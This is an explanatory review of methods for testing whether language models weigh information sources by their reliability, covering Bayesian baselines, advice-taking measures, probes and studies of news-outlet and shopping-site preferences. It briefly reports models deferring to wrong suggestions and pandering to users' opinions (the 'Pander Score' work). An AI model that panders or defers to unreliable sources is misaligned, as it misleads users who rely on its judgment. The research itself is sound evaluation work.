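# Testing whether language models represent the reliability of their information sources

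## What it means for a model to represent a source's reliability

A language model answers questions partly from what it learned in training and partly from text it is given, such as news articles, search results, a user's remarks, or other models' output. The sources of that text, whether people or systems, differ in how often they are right, and a source can be reliable on some subjects but not others. Researchers studying source reliability test whether a model's answers, and the computations that produce them, reflect these differences.

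Suppose a village forecaster puts out a weekly bulletin. Her river forecasts came true in 18 of the last 20 weeks, but only 2 of her 20 medical tips were right. A model reads both records along with her new bulletin, which says that the river will rise on Friday and that goose fat brings down a fever. When asked whether each claim is true, the model should lean towards yes for the river and no for the goose fat, even though the same person made both claims in the same bulletin.

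The forecaster is the *source*. Her *reliability* is the probability that her claims in a given *domain* are correct. A domain is a class of claims, such as river forecasts or medical advice, over which that probability stays roughly constant. The model's *credence* in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. The model can give this probability as a number in its output, or an experimenter can read it from the model's next-word probabilities.

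To say that the model "represents" her reliability can mean four different things:

- Rating: asked how good she is on rivers or on medicine, the model gives the right verdict.
- Dependence: its credence in a claim changes when the claim comes from her instead of someone else.
- Tracking: that change has the direction and size that her accuracy in the domain warrants.
- Internal cause: some state inside the network carries her reliability, and that state produces the change in credence.

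A model can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the next. Showing this requires a standard for how much a source's accuracy justifies believing what she says. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides one.

### The ideal observer

Take a claim that is either true or false, and a source who endorses it. If her reliability is r, she endorses the claim with probability r when it is true and 1 − r when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is what Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call a natural measure of the quality of evidence. An ideal observer multiplies the odds of the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by that ratio:

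posterior odds = prior odds × r / (1 − r)

The observer still has to estimate r. If they start with a uniform prior, treating every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then see k correct claims out of n, they should expect the next claim to be correct with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule as its reference for models that predict coin tosses. The rule gives the following results for three records of twenty claims.

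| Track record | r | Factor on the odds | A claim at 50% moves to | A claim at 5% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 correct | 19/22 | 19/3 | 86% | 25% |
| 10 of 20 correct | 1/2 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 of 20 correct | 3/22 | 3/19 | 14% | under 1% |

When the forecaster makes a claim about the river, the odds that it is true increase by a factor of a little more than six. An endorsement from a source who has been right 10 times out of 20 leaves the odds unchanged. The forecaster's endorsement of goose fat lowers the odds that it works.

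That last result depends on the prior more than the others do. A uniform prior allows for sources who are wrong nearly all the time, and not everyone grants that such sources are common. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) compares two models from philosophy. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, so her reports are at worst useless. In Olsson and Angere's model, reliability extends down to "anti-reliability", where a report is evidence against what it claims. An observer who assumes that the worst sources only guess would attribute 2 out of 20 to bad luck and ignore the source, though a fair coin does that badly only about once in 5,000 tries.

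Collins and colleagues also asked 91 people to rate claims from 0 to 10 before and after hearing who had made them. On average, reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.9 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. The drop favours anti-reliability, but several of the unreliable sources, such as an oven salesperson on commission, had an obvious motive, whereas a bare list of failures gives no motive.

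The formula makes three assumptions, and a test that breaks one of them needs a different yardstick.

The factor changes when a question has more than two possible answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option questions and a source who spreads her errors evenly over the three wrong options. The factor becomes 3r/(1 − r), so the neutral point is an accuracy of 25%. A source with r = 3/22 multiplies the odds by 9/19 instead of 3/19.

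A source may also err more in one direction than the other. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on human learning that included a slanted news station. The station's experts endorsed a blue policy 90% of the time when blue was better, but endorsed green only 50% of the time when green was better. If each policy is better half the time, the experts are right 70% of the time, and the simple formula gives a factor of 7/3 for any endorsement. The correct factor is 1.8 for an endorsement of blue and 5 for an endorsement of green.

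The weight of two reports also depends on whether they are independent. If two forecasters have each been right 18 times out of 20 and looked at the river separately, their matching reports together multiply the odds by about 40. If one of them copied the other, the second report adds nothing.

### When the source and the claim are both in doubt

The forecaster's reliability is easy to judge because someone recorded how often the forecasts were right. Usually there is no such record, and the reader must judge the claim and the source together, using what they believe about each to assess the other. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the listener may become very slightly more inclined to believe it and much more inclined to think the stranger is unreliable.

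In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report changes both how likely the hearer thinks the claim is and how reliable she thinks the source is. Suppose a source is equally likely to be someone who always reports the truth or someone who answers by flipping a coin, and the source asserts a claim that the hearer thinks is 10% likely. The hearer's credence in the claim rises to 25%, while her credence that the source is truthful falls from 50% to 17%. If she had initially thought the claim was 90% likely, both would have risen.

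Hahn and colleagues contrast expectation-based updating, which judges a source by the plausibility of its claims, with an outcome-based strategy, which compares the source's past claims with what turned out to be the case. In their simulations, agents who used expectation-based updating ended up about as accurate as agents who gave every source the same moderate trust, but they polarised more. Even agents who never communicated with each other could become certain of opposite things, which did not happen under fixed trust.

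If a model gives a claim low credence after a source endorses it, there are two possible explanations. The model may discount the source, or it may find the claim absurd and trust the source less for making it. Showing the model which of the source's past claims were true removes most of the ambiguity, and comparing the same claim across two sources removes more. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, participants who could learn the truth from feedback generally distinguished helpful, random and lying stations, although they initially assumed that a station was helpful. They had difficulty spotting slant when the feedback was noisier.

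### Why one sense does not bring the next

A model can rate a source's reliability correctly without the rating affecting its answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources contradict each other, one with 7 of 8 earlier reports confirmed and the other with 4 of 8. The model had to name the source with the better history and, in a separate request, choose which of the two reported states the evidence supported. The researchers then swapped the histories and changed nothing else. By the formula above, 7 out of 8 gives a factor of 4 and 4 out of 8 gives a factor of 1, so if the sources did not differ in any other way, an ideal observer would switch its answer each time the histories were swapped.

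GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time, and the swap moved its choices by 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source in 99.5% of cases, but the swap moved its choices by 0.0 points. This shows that history never determined Qwen's choices, though history may still have shifted its credence by too little to change a forced choice.

A model's answers can depend on who the source is but only weakly on how accurate the source is. Guo and colleagues added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was right. In three small models, the professor shifted the answers most, and the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects. For two of the models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the researchers then stated the source's accuracy, from 0% to 100%. Raising it from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested option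 by 361, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models still moved towards the suggestion when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, or even 0%.

Both models moved away from X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X, so they were able to move away from an option. But they failed to infer from a source's low accuracy that they should move away from its answer. Both models are very small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

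A model's strong response to a source's stated accuracy does not by itself show that it tracks the source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that a Gemma model's rate of deference to a wrong suggestion rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated reliability went from 20% to 90%. Deference should rise with reliability, but whether it rose by the right amount depends on how confident the model was beforehand. The paper rightly calls its measure sensitivity and makes no claim about calibration.

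Even if a model tracks accuracy, with credences that match the formula, this doesn't show how it does so internally. It might store something like "good on rivers, bad on medicine" and use that. It might instead go back over the list for every question, or respond to how often the word "correct" appears near the forecaster's name.

Li and colleagues show that models can give the same estimate from two forms of evidence but update it differently. They gave models either a record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of its counts, which are the same evidence to an ideal observer, and followed each with the same sixteen new tosses. Even when the researchers matched the two estimates before the new tosses, the estimates diverged in five of the six models they ran locally, with one shifting 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the other. Likewise, being told that a forecaster is right 86% of the time and seeing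 that 18 of her 20 forecasts were right can lead a model to the same credence now but different credences after her next mistake.

Researchers can look for a representation of reliability in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as the source's reliability, from those numbers. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes as a result. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

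A successful probe shows that a model's internal states carry information about a source's reliability, but not that the model uses it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though the tree makes no use of it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses that example to separate carrying information about something from representing it, which requires that later processing be sensitive to the content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar condition from the philosopher Harding, that the system must use the information to perform a task, but objects to tying representation to one task at a time. If a model represents something, that fact should help explain its behaviour across many tasks. In the forecaster's case, a single internal state should affect the model's rating of her, its choice of whom to consult and its credence in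 her next claim. This standard is demanding, but it seems necessary for claiming that a model "knows" whom to trust.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, applied all three steps to news outlets. They showed a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, the same articles under the mastheads of eight newspapers and broadcasters, and asked whether the source was credible. A probe separated high-credibility from low-credibility outlets perfectly at every layer, even the first, where it could hardly have been reading more than the outlet's name, so probes need controls for this. But in the patching test, copying activations from a *Daily Mail* run into a *National Enquirer* run had almost no effect through the first 60% of the layers and began to shift the model's answer at layer 19. Steering along the direction they found there cut the outlet's power to override the article's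 content by 41%.

This is good evidence that an internal state causes the rating the model gives when asked about the outlet's credibility. It doesn't show whether the same state controls how strongly the model believes what the outlet reports on a given subject.

### Where the method comes from

Most of these experiments descend from developmental psychology, especially studies in which a child chooses between two informants. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026) describes the procedure that Koenig and colleagues used in 2004. Two speakers name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. They then give different names, "mido" and "toma", to an object the child has never seen. The children consistently accepted the accurate speaker's name for it. The object has to be unfamiliar so that the children can choose between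 the names only by using the speakers' past accuracy.

Children who prefer one speaker's claim might reason that the speaker is competent, or they might simply pay more attention to the speaker whose words match what they see. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, separated these explanations by reversing the usual order. Their 42 five-year-olds heard the conflicting names first and found out only afterwards which speaker was accurate, so neither speaker's accuracy could affect the children's attention while they learned the names. Of the 37 who picked a single object, 29 picked the one that the accurate speaker had named, and 16 of those 29 gave her reliability as the reason. A test of a language model can likewise present the disputed claims before the evidence of each source's accuracy.

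The wording of the question also matters. In a 2009 experiment by Sabbagh and Shafman, which Banerjee and Gangopadhyay recount, children could say which object an ignorant speaker had called a "modi", but when asked which object *is* a modi, they tended to choose the knowledgeable speaker's object. They had remembered the ignorant speaker's claim without endorsing it. The preference for accurate speakers is not universal, since the 24 children in Banerjee and Gangopadhyay's own study, aged four to seven, remembered new names for new objects from accurate and inaccurate speakers alike.

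*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) presents the two informants in a prompt. In a fictional river village, one forecaster is right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, and six models judge new claims that one or the other endorses. Testing whether trust stays within a domain takes more than this, preferably two sources who are each more reliable in a different domain. When asked whom they would consult, all six models chose the stronger forecaster in 96 to 100% of trials, but their credences varied much more. The source contrast is the credence when the stronger source endorses a claim minus the credence when the weaker one does. For a new river forecast at even odds, the formula gives a contrast of 36 points. The models' contrasts ranged from 15.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 in Qwen3.5-27B. Llama's contrast was therefore less than half the formula's, even though it almost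 never failed to pick the better forecaster. This comparison is rough because the ideal contrast shrinks for claims that start far from even odds.

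## Measuring trust from a model's answers

In Guan's river village scenario, all six models almost always chose the better forecaster, but that forecaster's endorsement changed one model's credences more than two and a half times as much as another's. An experimenter who recorded only the choices would have concluded that the models trusted her about equally.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model estimates some quantity at 100. It then reads that source A puts the figure at 200, and it revises its estimate to 160. In a separate run, source B gives the same figure of 200 and the model revises to 140. Psychologists who study advice-taking score such answers by *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the source's estimate that the person moves:

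weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (source's estimate − first estimate)

The weight is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose the experimenter makes A and B disagree and asks the model which is right. A model that gives A a slightly higher probability of being right, and always gives its most probable answer, will pick A every time.

| Measure | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.6 | 0.4 |
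| Share of forced choices won | 100% | 0% |
| Share of final answers equal to the source's figure | 0% | 0% |
| Order of the updates | larger | smaller |

The choice share exaggerates a modest difference in trust. Counting how often the model adopts the source's figure outright understates trust, showing none in either source. The order of the updates is correct, but it would be the same if the model had moved to 101 for A and 100.5 for B.

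### Choices between sources

The choice share needs only one readable answer per question, so it works with any model. It shows which of two sources a model prefers, but is a poor measure of how strong that preference is.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In some runs they asked for an estimate, and in others they asked which source the model would rely on most. When an analyst stood alone against the other three and cited impossible statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 named the analyst as most credible in 84% of cases and Qwen 32B in 76%. On a scale where 0 is the average of the other sources and 1 is the analyst's figure, Claude's estimates gave the analyst a weight of 0.67 and Qwen's gave 0.24. Qwen therefore gave the analyst about as much weight as a plain average of the four sources would (0.25),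 even though it usually named the analyst as the most credible.

Reading the probabilities of the answers, instead of only the winning answer, recovers some of the lost strength. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. They read the probabilities of the two answer letters with and without a source on each table:

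source preference = P(option A, sources named) − P(option A, no sources named)

If the model chooses option A 55% of the time without named sources and 70% of the time with them, its preference for A's source over B's is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for option A itself.

A forced choice also makes a model pick an answer even when it has no good reason to prefer one. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". With no sources named, Qwen2.5-32B put 59% of its probability on that option and OLMo-2-7B put 0.2%, a difference the two-option test could not show. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the types of source in the same order, so the forced choice had not created the ranking. Abstention can also be used to measure trust, because naming the sources should make a model abstain less if it treats one source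 as more trustworthy. For most of the 13 models, naming them made little difference.

### Adopting a wrong answer

Many experiments suggest a wrong answer, attribute it to a source, and count how often the model gives that answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* defines two versions of this rate:

raw rate = answers matching the suggested wrong option / all valid answers

conditioned rate = the same count and total, using only questions the model answered correctly without the suggestion

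GPT-5.4 had a raw rate of 21.4% and a conditioned rate of 10.1%. The raw rate is higher because it includes questions the model had already answered wrong, sometimes by choosing the option that the source later suggested. The conditioned rate is better, but it still counts lucky guesses as correct answers. It also uses a different set of questions for each model, which makes the models harder to compare.

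A model that ignores every source gets a perfect conditioned rate of zero, so the experiment also needs correct suggestions. When an expert suggested the right option, accuracy across the four models in that audit rose from 49% to 85%, so they could benefit from advice.

Even a high conditioned rate doesn't show that a model trusts a source too much. Suppose a model is 70% confident in the right answer to a two-option question, and a source that is 80% reliable endorses the other. The model's odds of 7 to 3 for its own answer are weaker than the source's 4 to 1 against it, so an ideal observer, which uses the evidence correctly, would switch and get the question wrong. At 90% confidence, the odds for its own answer would be 9 to 1, and it would keep that answer.

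*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence in nine models. The more likely a model was to answer correctly alone, the more reliable a source had to be to help it. When a model's chance of answering correctly alone was 10%, eight of the nine models gained even from a source that was always wrong, if its answers were close to correct. The rate at which a model adopts a source's answers is evidence of over-trust only if the experimenter also knows how well the model answers those questions alone.

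### Credence in points and in log-odds

The *source contrast* is the gap in credence when a better rather than a worse source endorses the same claim. Unlike a choice share, it can show that a difference in trust is small. However, it can understate the difference when credences are near 0% or 100%, because they can't move much further in that direction.

In the earlier example, an endorsement from a source who was right 18 times out of 20 multiplies the odds of a claim by 19/3, and an endorsement from a source who was right 10 times out of 20 leaves them unchanged. The difference between the probabilities an ideal observer should assign after each endorsement therefore depends on how probable the claim was beforehand.

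| Credence with the worse source | With the better source | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 | 1.85 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 | 1.85 |

Floors and ceilings of this kind can produce a false finding. Suppose a source is equally reliable on rivers and medicine, but the river claims start at 50% and the medical claims at 5%. An ideal observer's contrasts will be 36 points for rivers and 20 points for medicine, so it would look as if the observer trusted the source less on medicine.

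The last column avoids this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(r / (1 − r))

On a log-odds scale, the same evidence adds the same amount whatever the claim's starting probability. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses the scale for this reason. A move from 50% to 55% is 0.2 in log-odds, while a move from 95% to 99% is about 1.65, even though it is smaller in percentage points.

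When a test includes several levels of reliability, the sum also gives a slope to compare the model's with. An ideal observer's log-odds, plotted against ln(r / (1 − r)), fall on a line with a slope of 1. When Guo and colleagues told the two small models how accurate a source was, the models' slopes were roughly 0.25 and 0.07. Botas and colleagues fit a similar slope to measure how far a model's answers follow the user's opinion. They fit it separately for each of 349 propositions and then average, so that differences in the propositions' plausibility do not affect the result. Their ideal slope is 0 because their prompts offer opinions without new evidence.

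Log-odds have the opposite weakness to percentage points, since they magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the effect of the better source's record in the table, and an answer of 100% has infinite log-odds. Analysts usually cap such values, but then the result depends on the cap. It's better to choose claims that start near 50%, where neither scale distorts differences much, and to report results on both scales.

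### Getting a credence out of a model

The credence a model states as a number often differs from the one read from the probabilities of its next words, or *tokens*. On hard ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same items. If a model says it is almost certain of everything, a better source can barely raise its stated credence, even when its token probabilities still have room to rise. Models also sometimes reply without a number that a program can read.

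Token probabilities are not a simple measure of belief either. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability.

The change also altered how the answers ranked. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%, while for stated confidence it stayed at 70%, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction, which suggests that a source test should keep everything except the source word for word the same.

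Users mostly read ordinary prose, which neither method covers. Botas and colleagues had two other models read each response and estimate what someone who wrote it would consider a fair bet on the claim. They averaged the two estimates when these were within 0.2 of each other and discarded the response otherwise. The judges' scores correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human raters. Their method detects when a model softens its wording for a trusted source without changing its verdict, but it also adds the judges' errors to the model's.

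When a model's token probabilities are available, it makes sense to collect them and the model's stated numbers in separate runs. The choice of method hardly matters if the source contrast has the same sign and roughly the same size in both. Otherwise, the experimenter has measured an effect of the prompt.

### Weight of advice

Weight of advice suits questions with numerical answers and has the longest record in studies of people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 independent samples. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives a typical average of 0.3, which means that people favour their own estimates over the advice.

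The weight a model should give a source depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and average zero, the best weight is the model's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A model that is typically off by 20 should give a weight of 0.8 to a source that is typically off by 10, and 0.2 to one that is typically off by 40.

Some methods from the human research do not carry over well. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses the absolute size of each movement and caps weights at 1, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* drops the 3% of cases in which the final estimate fell outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. These steps are harmless if nobody has reason to move away from the advice. But suppose the model starts at 100, a source with a terrible record says 200, and the model moves to 60. The signed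 formula gives a weight of −0.4, while absolute values give 0.4, the same weight as source B in the opening example. A test of source reliability has to keep the sign, because moving away may be the correct response.

The ratio is also unstable when the first estimate and the advice are close together, and it is undefined when they are equal. *Belief Revision and Delusions* had to exclude 2.33% of answers for that reason. If the model's first estimate is 100, the advice is 102 and the model's final estimate is 104, the weight is 2. A few such cases can badly distort an average.

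*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares two remedies. One keeps only cases with gaps of at least five units and limits the weights to between 0 and 1. The other fits a single weight to all the answers by least squares, so each case's influence is proportional to the square of its gap. With a language model, it is easier to take its first estimate and set the source's figure at, say, double that.

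With several sources, the gap can also shrink because some of the others agree with the analyst. If the analyst says 200 and the three others say 100, the gap is 100. If two of the others switch to 200, their average rises to 167 and the gap falls to 33, so a random variation of 10 in the model's estimate changes the weight by 0.3 instead of 0.1. Pradhan and Goley therefore draw their main comparisons between cases where the same number of sources agree with the analyst.

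An average can mislead even when every ratio is sound. *In human–machine trust* cites a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean weight may conceal a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.3 could come from a model that always moves 30% of the way to the source's figure, or from one that adopts the figure in three runs out of ten and ignores it in the rest. A histogram of the weights distinguishes the two cases.

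### Ranking updates by reliability

When a test has many sources, a rank correlation shows whether the model changes its answer more for the more reliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models for a number, told them what a named news site had said, and asked again. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the absolute size of each update and the site's reliability score. The correlation is 1 if the order of the updates matches the order of the scores and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

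Because the measure uses only order, it needs no theory of how large an update should be. It also can't distinguish a model that gives the best source a weight of 0.9 and the worst 0.1 from one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. And since it takes the absolute value of each update, moving away from a source counts as trusting it.

Mixing questions in the calculation causes a less obvious problem. A model may change its estimate of a country's population by millions but its estimate of a class size by only two or three. The ranking of updates by size then mostly reflects differences between the questions, which can almost completely hide a real effect of reliability.

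Ashkinaze and colleagues provide a second measure that avoids this. It compares pairs of sources on the same question, with the claim distorted by the same factor, and gives the share of pairs in which the model moved its answer further for the more reliable source. Ties count as half, so a model that ignores both sources in 90% of pairs and favours the better one in the rest scores only 0.55. The share of ties should therefore be reported with the score. Their 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52. Ties probably don't explain why these scores are so close to 0.5. The models left their answers unchanged in about 48% of trials, and if half the pairs were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the model favoured the more reliable source in 54% of the other pairs.

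### Routine controls

Most of the errors that remain have cheap remedies, whichever measure the experimenter uses.

- *Both orders of presentation.* Many models favour the first or second option wherever it comes from. Showing every conflict both ways round stops this from passing for trust. A strong position bias can still drown out a preference, and Schuster and colleagues found weaker source preferences in models with more of it.
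- *The claim with no source.* This catches a model that simply finds the claim plausible. The wording needs care. When Schuster and colleagues wrote "No source available" above a table, every model preferred the attributed table. When they left the line out, the preference weakened, perhaps because a table without a label might still have a source.
- *A neutral sentence of similar length.* Some answers change whenever the prompt changes. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* included a filler sentence but did not report how often it moved a model to the particular wrong option under test, so its smallest adoption rates, such as 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the source was another AI, may be noise.
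- *An invented source name.* A real newspaper brings its politics and readership with it. A made-up "Herald" in a made-up town tests the type of source alone, once the experimenter has checked that the model recognises it as a newspaper.
- *Several wordings.* Rankings usually survive rewording better than sizes do. Ten of Schuster and colleagues' 13 models kept exactly the same ranking of source types under a reworded instruction. In Botas and colleagues' test, each model's score differed by 8 to 22 points, on a scale where 100 means full deference, depending on which of two systems had written the conversational prompts.
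- *The same claim under every source.* If the expert's wrong answers are more tempting than the student's, the expert will seem more trusted. The sentence around the claim should match too. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the expert "chose" an option but the student "guessed" it.
- *A claim the model can verify came from the source.* "The newspaper says 200" is hearsay if a user reports it, and the model may be doubting the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues told two models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, and the results hardly changed.
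- *Statistics computed over claims.* Asking 50 questions 100 times each doesn't produce 5,000 independent observations. If a source wins 70% of the conflicts and each conflict always comes out the same way, the margin of error is about 13 points, but an analysis that treats every answer as independent will put it at 1.3. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the claims and keeps all the answers to a claim together.

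Experimenters should also report unusable answers separately for each source. If a model refuses to answer more often when the source is dubious, dropping the refusals removes some of the distrust the test is meant to measure.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which source does the model side with? | Choice share, or the change in option probability | How often it abstains when it can |
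| Can a source talk the model out of a right answer? | Conditioned adoption rate | The same rate after a neutral sentence, and the effect of right suggestions |
| Does reliability change belief by the right amount? | Source contrast in log-odds, or the slope over several levels | The contrast in points and the starting credence |
| How far does a numerical estimate move? | Signed weight of advice | The distribution of weights |
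| Does trust increase with reliability over many sources? | Rank correlation within the same claim | The size of the updates and the share of ties |

The log-odds contrast is the best default for testing whether a model trusts a source in one domain and distrusts it in another, because the model seldom starts with the same credence in claims from two domains. A choice share is a useful first check, but it can't show a difference between the domains once it reaches 100% in both. None of these measures shows how easily the model would change its mind about the source. Measuring that requires an estimate of evidence weight, the number of new observations that a belief counts for.

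## Testing trust in sources the model already knows

The simplest way to test a model's trust in sources is to attach a familiar name to a claim and see how the answer changes. A tester might attribute the same claim to Reuters in one prompt and to an obscure website in another, without giving any evidence about how reliable either source is. If the answers differ systematically, the difference must come from what the model learned in training. The names can be real, or they can be invented ones that the model will recognise as a type of source, such as a local newspaper or a civil registry.

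An experimenter can also ask the model how credible Reuters is. The answer is the model's *stated rating* of the source. The model's *revealed trust* is the reliability we can infer from how it uses the source's claims. The two can differ, so a good test collects both.

### What models say about news outlets

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, collected models' stated credibility ratings for 7,523 news websites. In the 2025 version of the paper, they gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, only each site's address and asked for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. GPT-4o gave reuters.com 1.0, and the other eight all gave it more than 0.9.

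The researchers compared the models' ratings with a composite of six sets of expert scores. Such experts consider things like corrections policies as well as accuracy, so their scores are only a rough guide to how often an outlet is right. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' scores and 0.79 with each other.

The second number is surprisingly high. If the models' ratings shared only what they have in common with the experts' ratings, two models would agree at only about 0.25, which is 0.50 × 0.50. The models must share something else, perhaps the same web pages about the outlets. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right.

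Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site. A rating of the wrong organisation doesn't measure trust in the intended source, so it's worth asking the model to identify each source before rating it, and letting it say when it can't.

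Stated ratings also depend on the prompt. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets relative to the experts' scores. Under the default prompt, seven had favoured left-leaning ones.

### Ratings against choices

Schuster and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from their 13 open-weight models. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. In each of the 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, the two versions of the disputed fact were equally plausible, so the source was the only good reason to prefer one version over the other.

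Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution, government agencies and newspapers, to individual people and social media accounts. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Among sources of the same type, every model tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title mattered little.

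They then removed the tables and asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, such as the "Melvidra News Press" or "Matthew Chen". Testing 15 pairings of sources on 13 models gave 195 comparisons between the direct answer and the earlier choices. In 139 of them, the direct answer favoured the same source more strongly than the choices had. In 38, the direct answer and the choices significantly favoured opposite sources.

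The 139 cases are easier to explain than the 38 reversals, since a model can be nearly certain which source is more credible while rating the difference as small. The reversals tended to involve models whose original choices were unusual. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people over older ones, and both reversed when asked.

An experimenter can compare the sizes as well as the directions by asking the model for each source's reliability as a number. Suppose a model rates a newspaper as right 90% of the time and a social media user as right 70% of the time. The two give different birth dates for someone, and one of the dates is correct. If nothing else favours either date, the newspaper's has a 79% probability of being correct by Bayes' rule. A model that assigns it 60% gives the difference in reliability less weight than its own ratings justify, and one that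 assigns it 95% gives the difference too much weight.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, made a similar comparison with real names. They asked 12 models to choose between pairs of news outlets, academic journals or shopping sites. In a separate test, the models saw two items, such as news stories, with the same content but different source labels, and had to pick the one with the higher journalistic standards. The two methods ranked the sources similarly for some models and quite differently for others.

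When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news accounts with fewer followers, but when it chose between stories, it favoured those from accounts with more followers.

Some of this disagreement may come from wording rather than from the difference between rating a source and using it. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year. If rewording alone can change a ranking, a gap between two methods with different wordings is hard to interpret. An experimenter should first ask for the ratings in two or three ways and measure how much they vary. A gap between ratings and choices is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation.

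### When the label outweighs the content

The items in these experiments differed only in their source. Agents on the web choose between items that also differ in other ways, so a preference for a source can lead them to a worse choice.

Khan and colleagues had models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each event. When the researchers showed the outlets' names, the larger models' choices shifted towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they swapped only the names between articles, the choices tended to follow the names, so right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The smaller models in the same families chose more evenly.

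An outlet's name is legitimate evidence about its reporting, so relying on it isn't necessarily a bias. A reader who can't check the facts in two articles can reasonably prefer the one from the outlet with the better record. The swaps show that the models rely heavily on names, but the experiment didn't measure how well names predict quality, so we can't tell whether the models rely on them too heavily.

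Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, came closer to measuring the harm from source preferences. They ran 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels or research papers. A separate language model, which couldn't see where an item came from, judged how many of the user's requirements each item met.

To find out which sites an agent preferred, the researchers compared items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also rotated every list of results so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three areas. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

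They then looked at pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other did and one more. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel with parking, a pool and breakfast. A hotel on one site offers all three, and a hotel on another site offers only the first two. Among pairs where the agent selected exactly one of the items, it selected the worse one this often:

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
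|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

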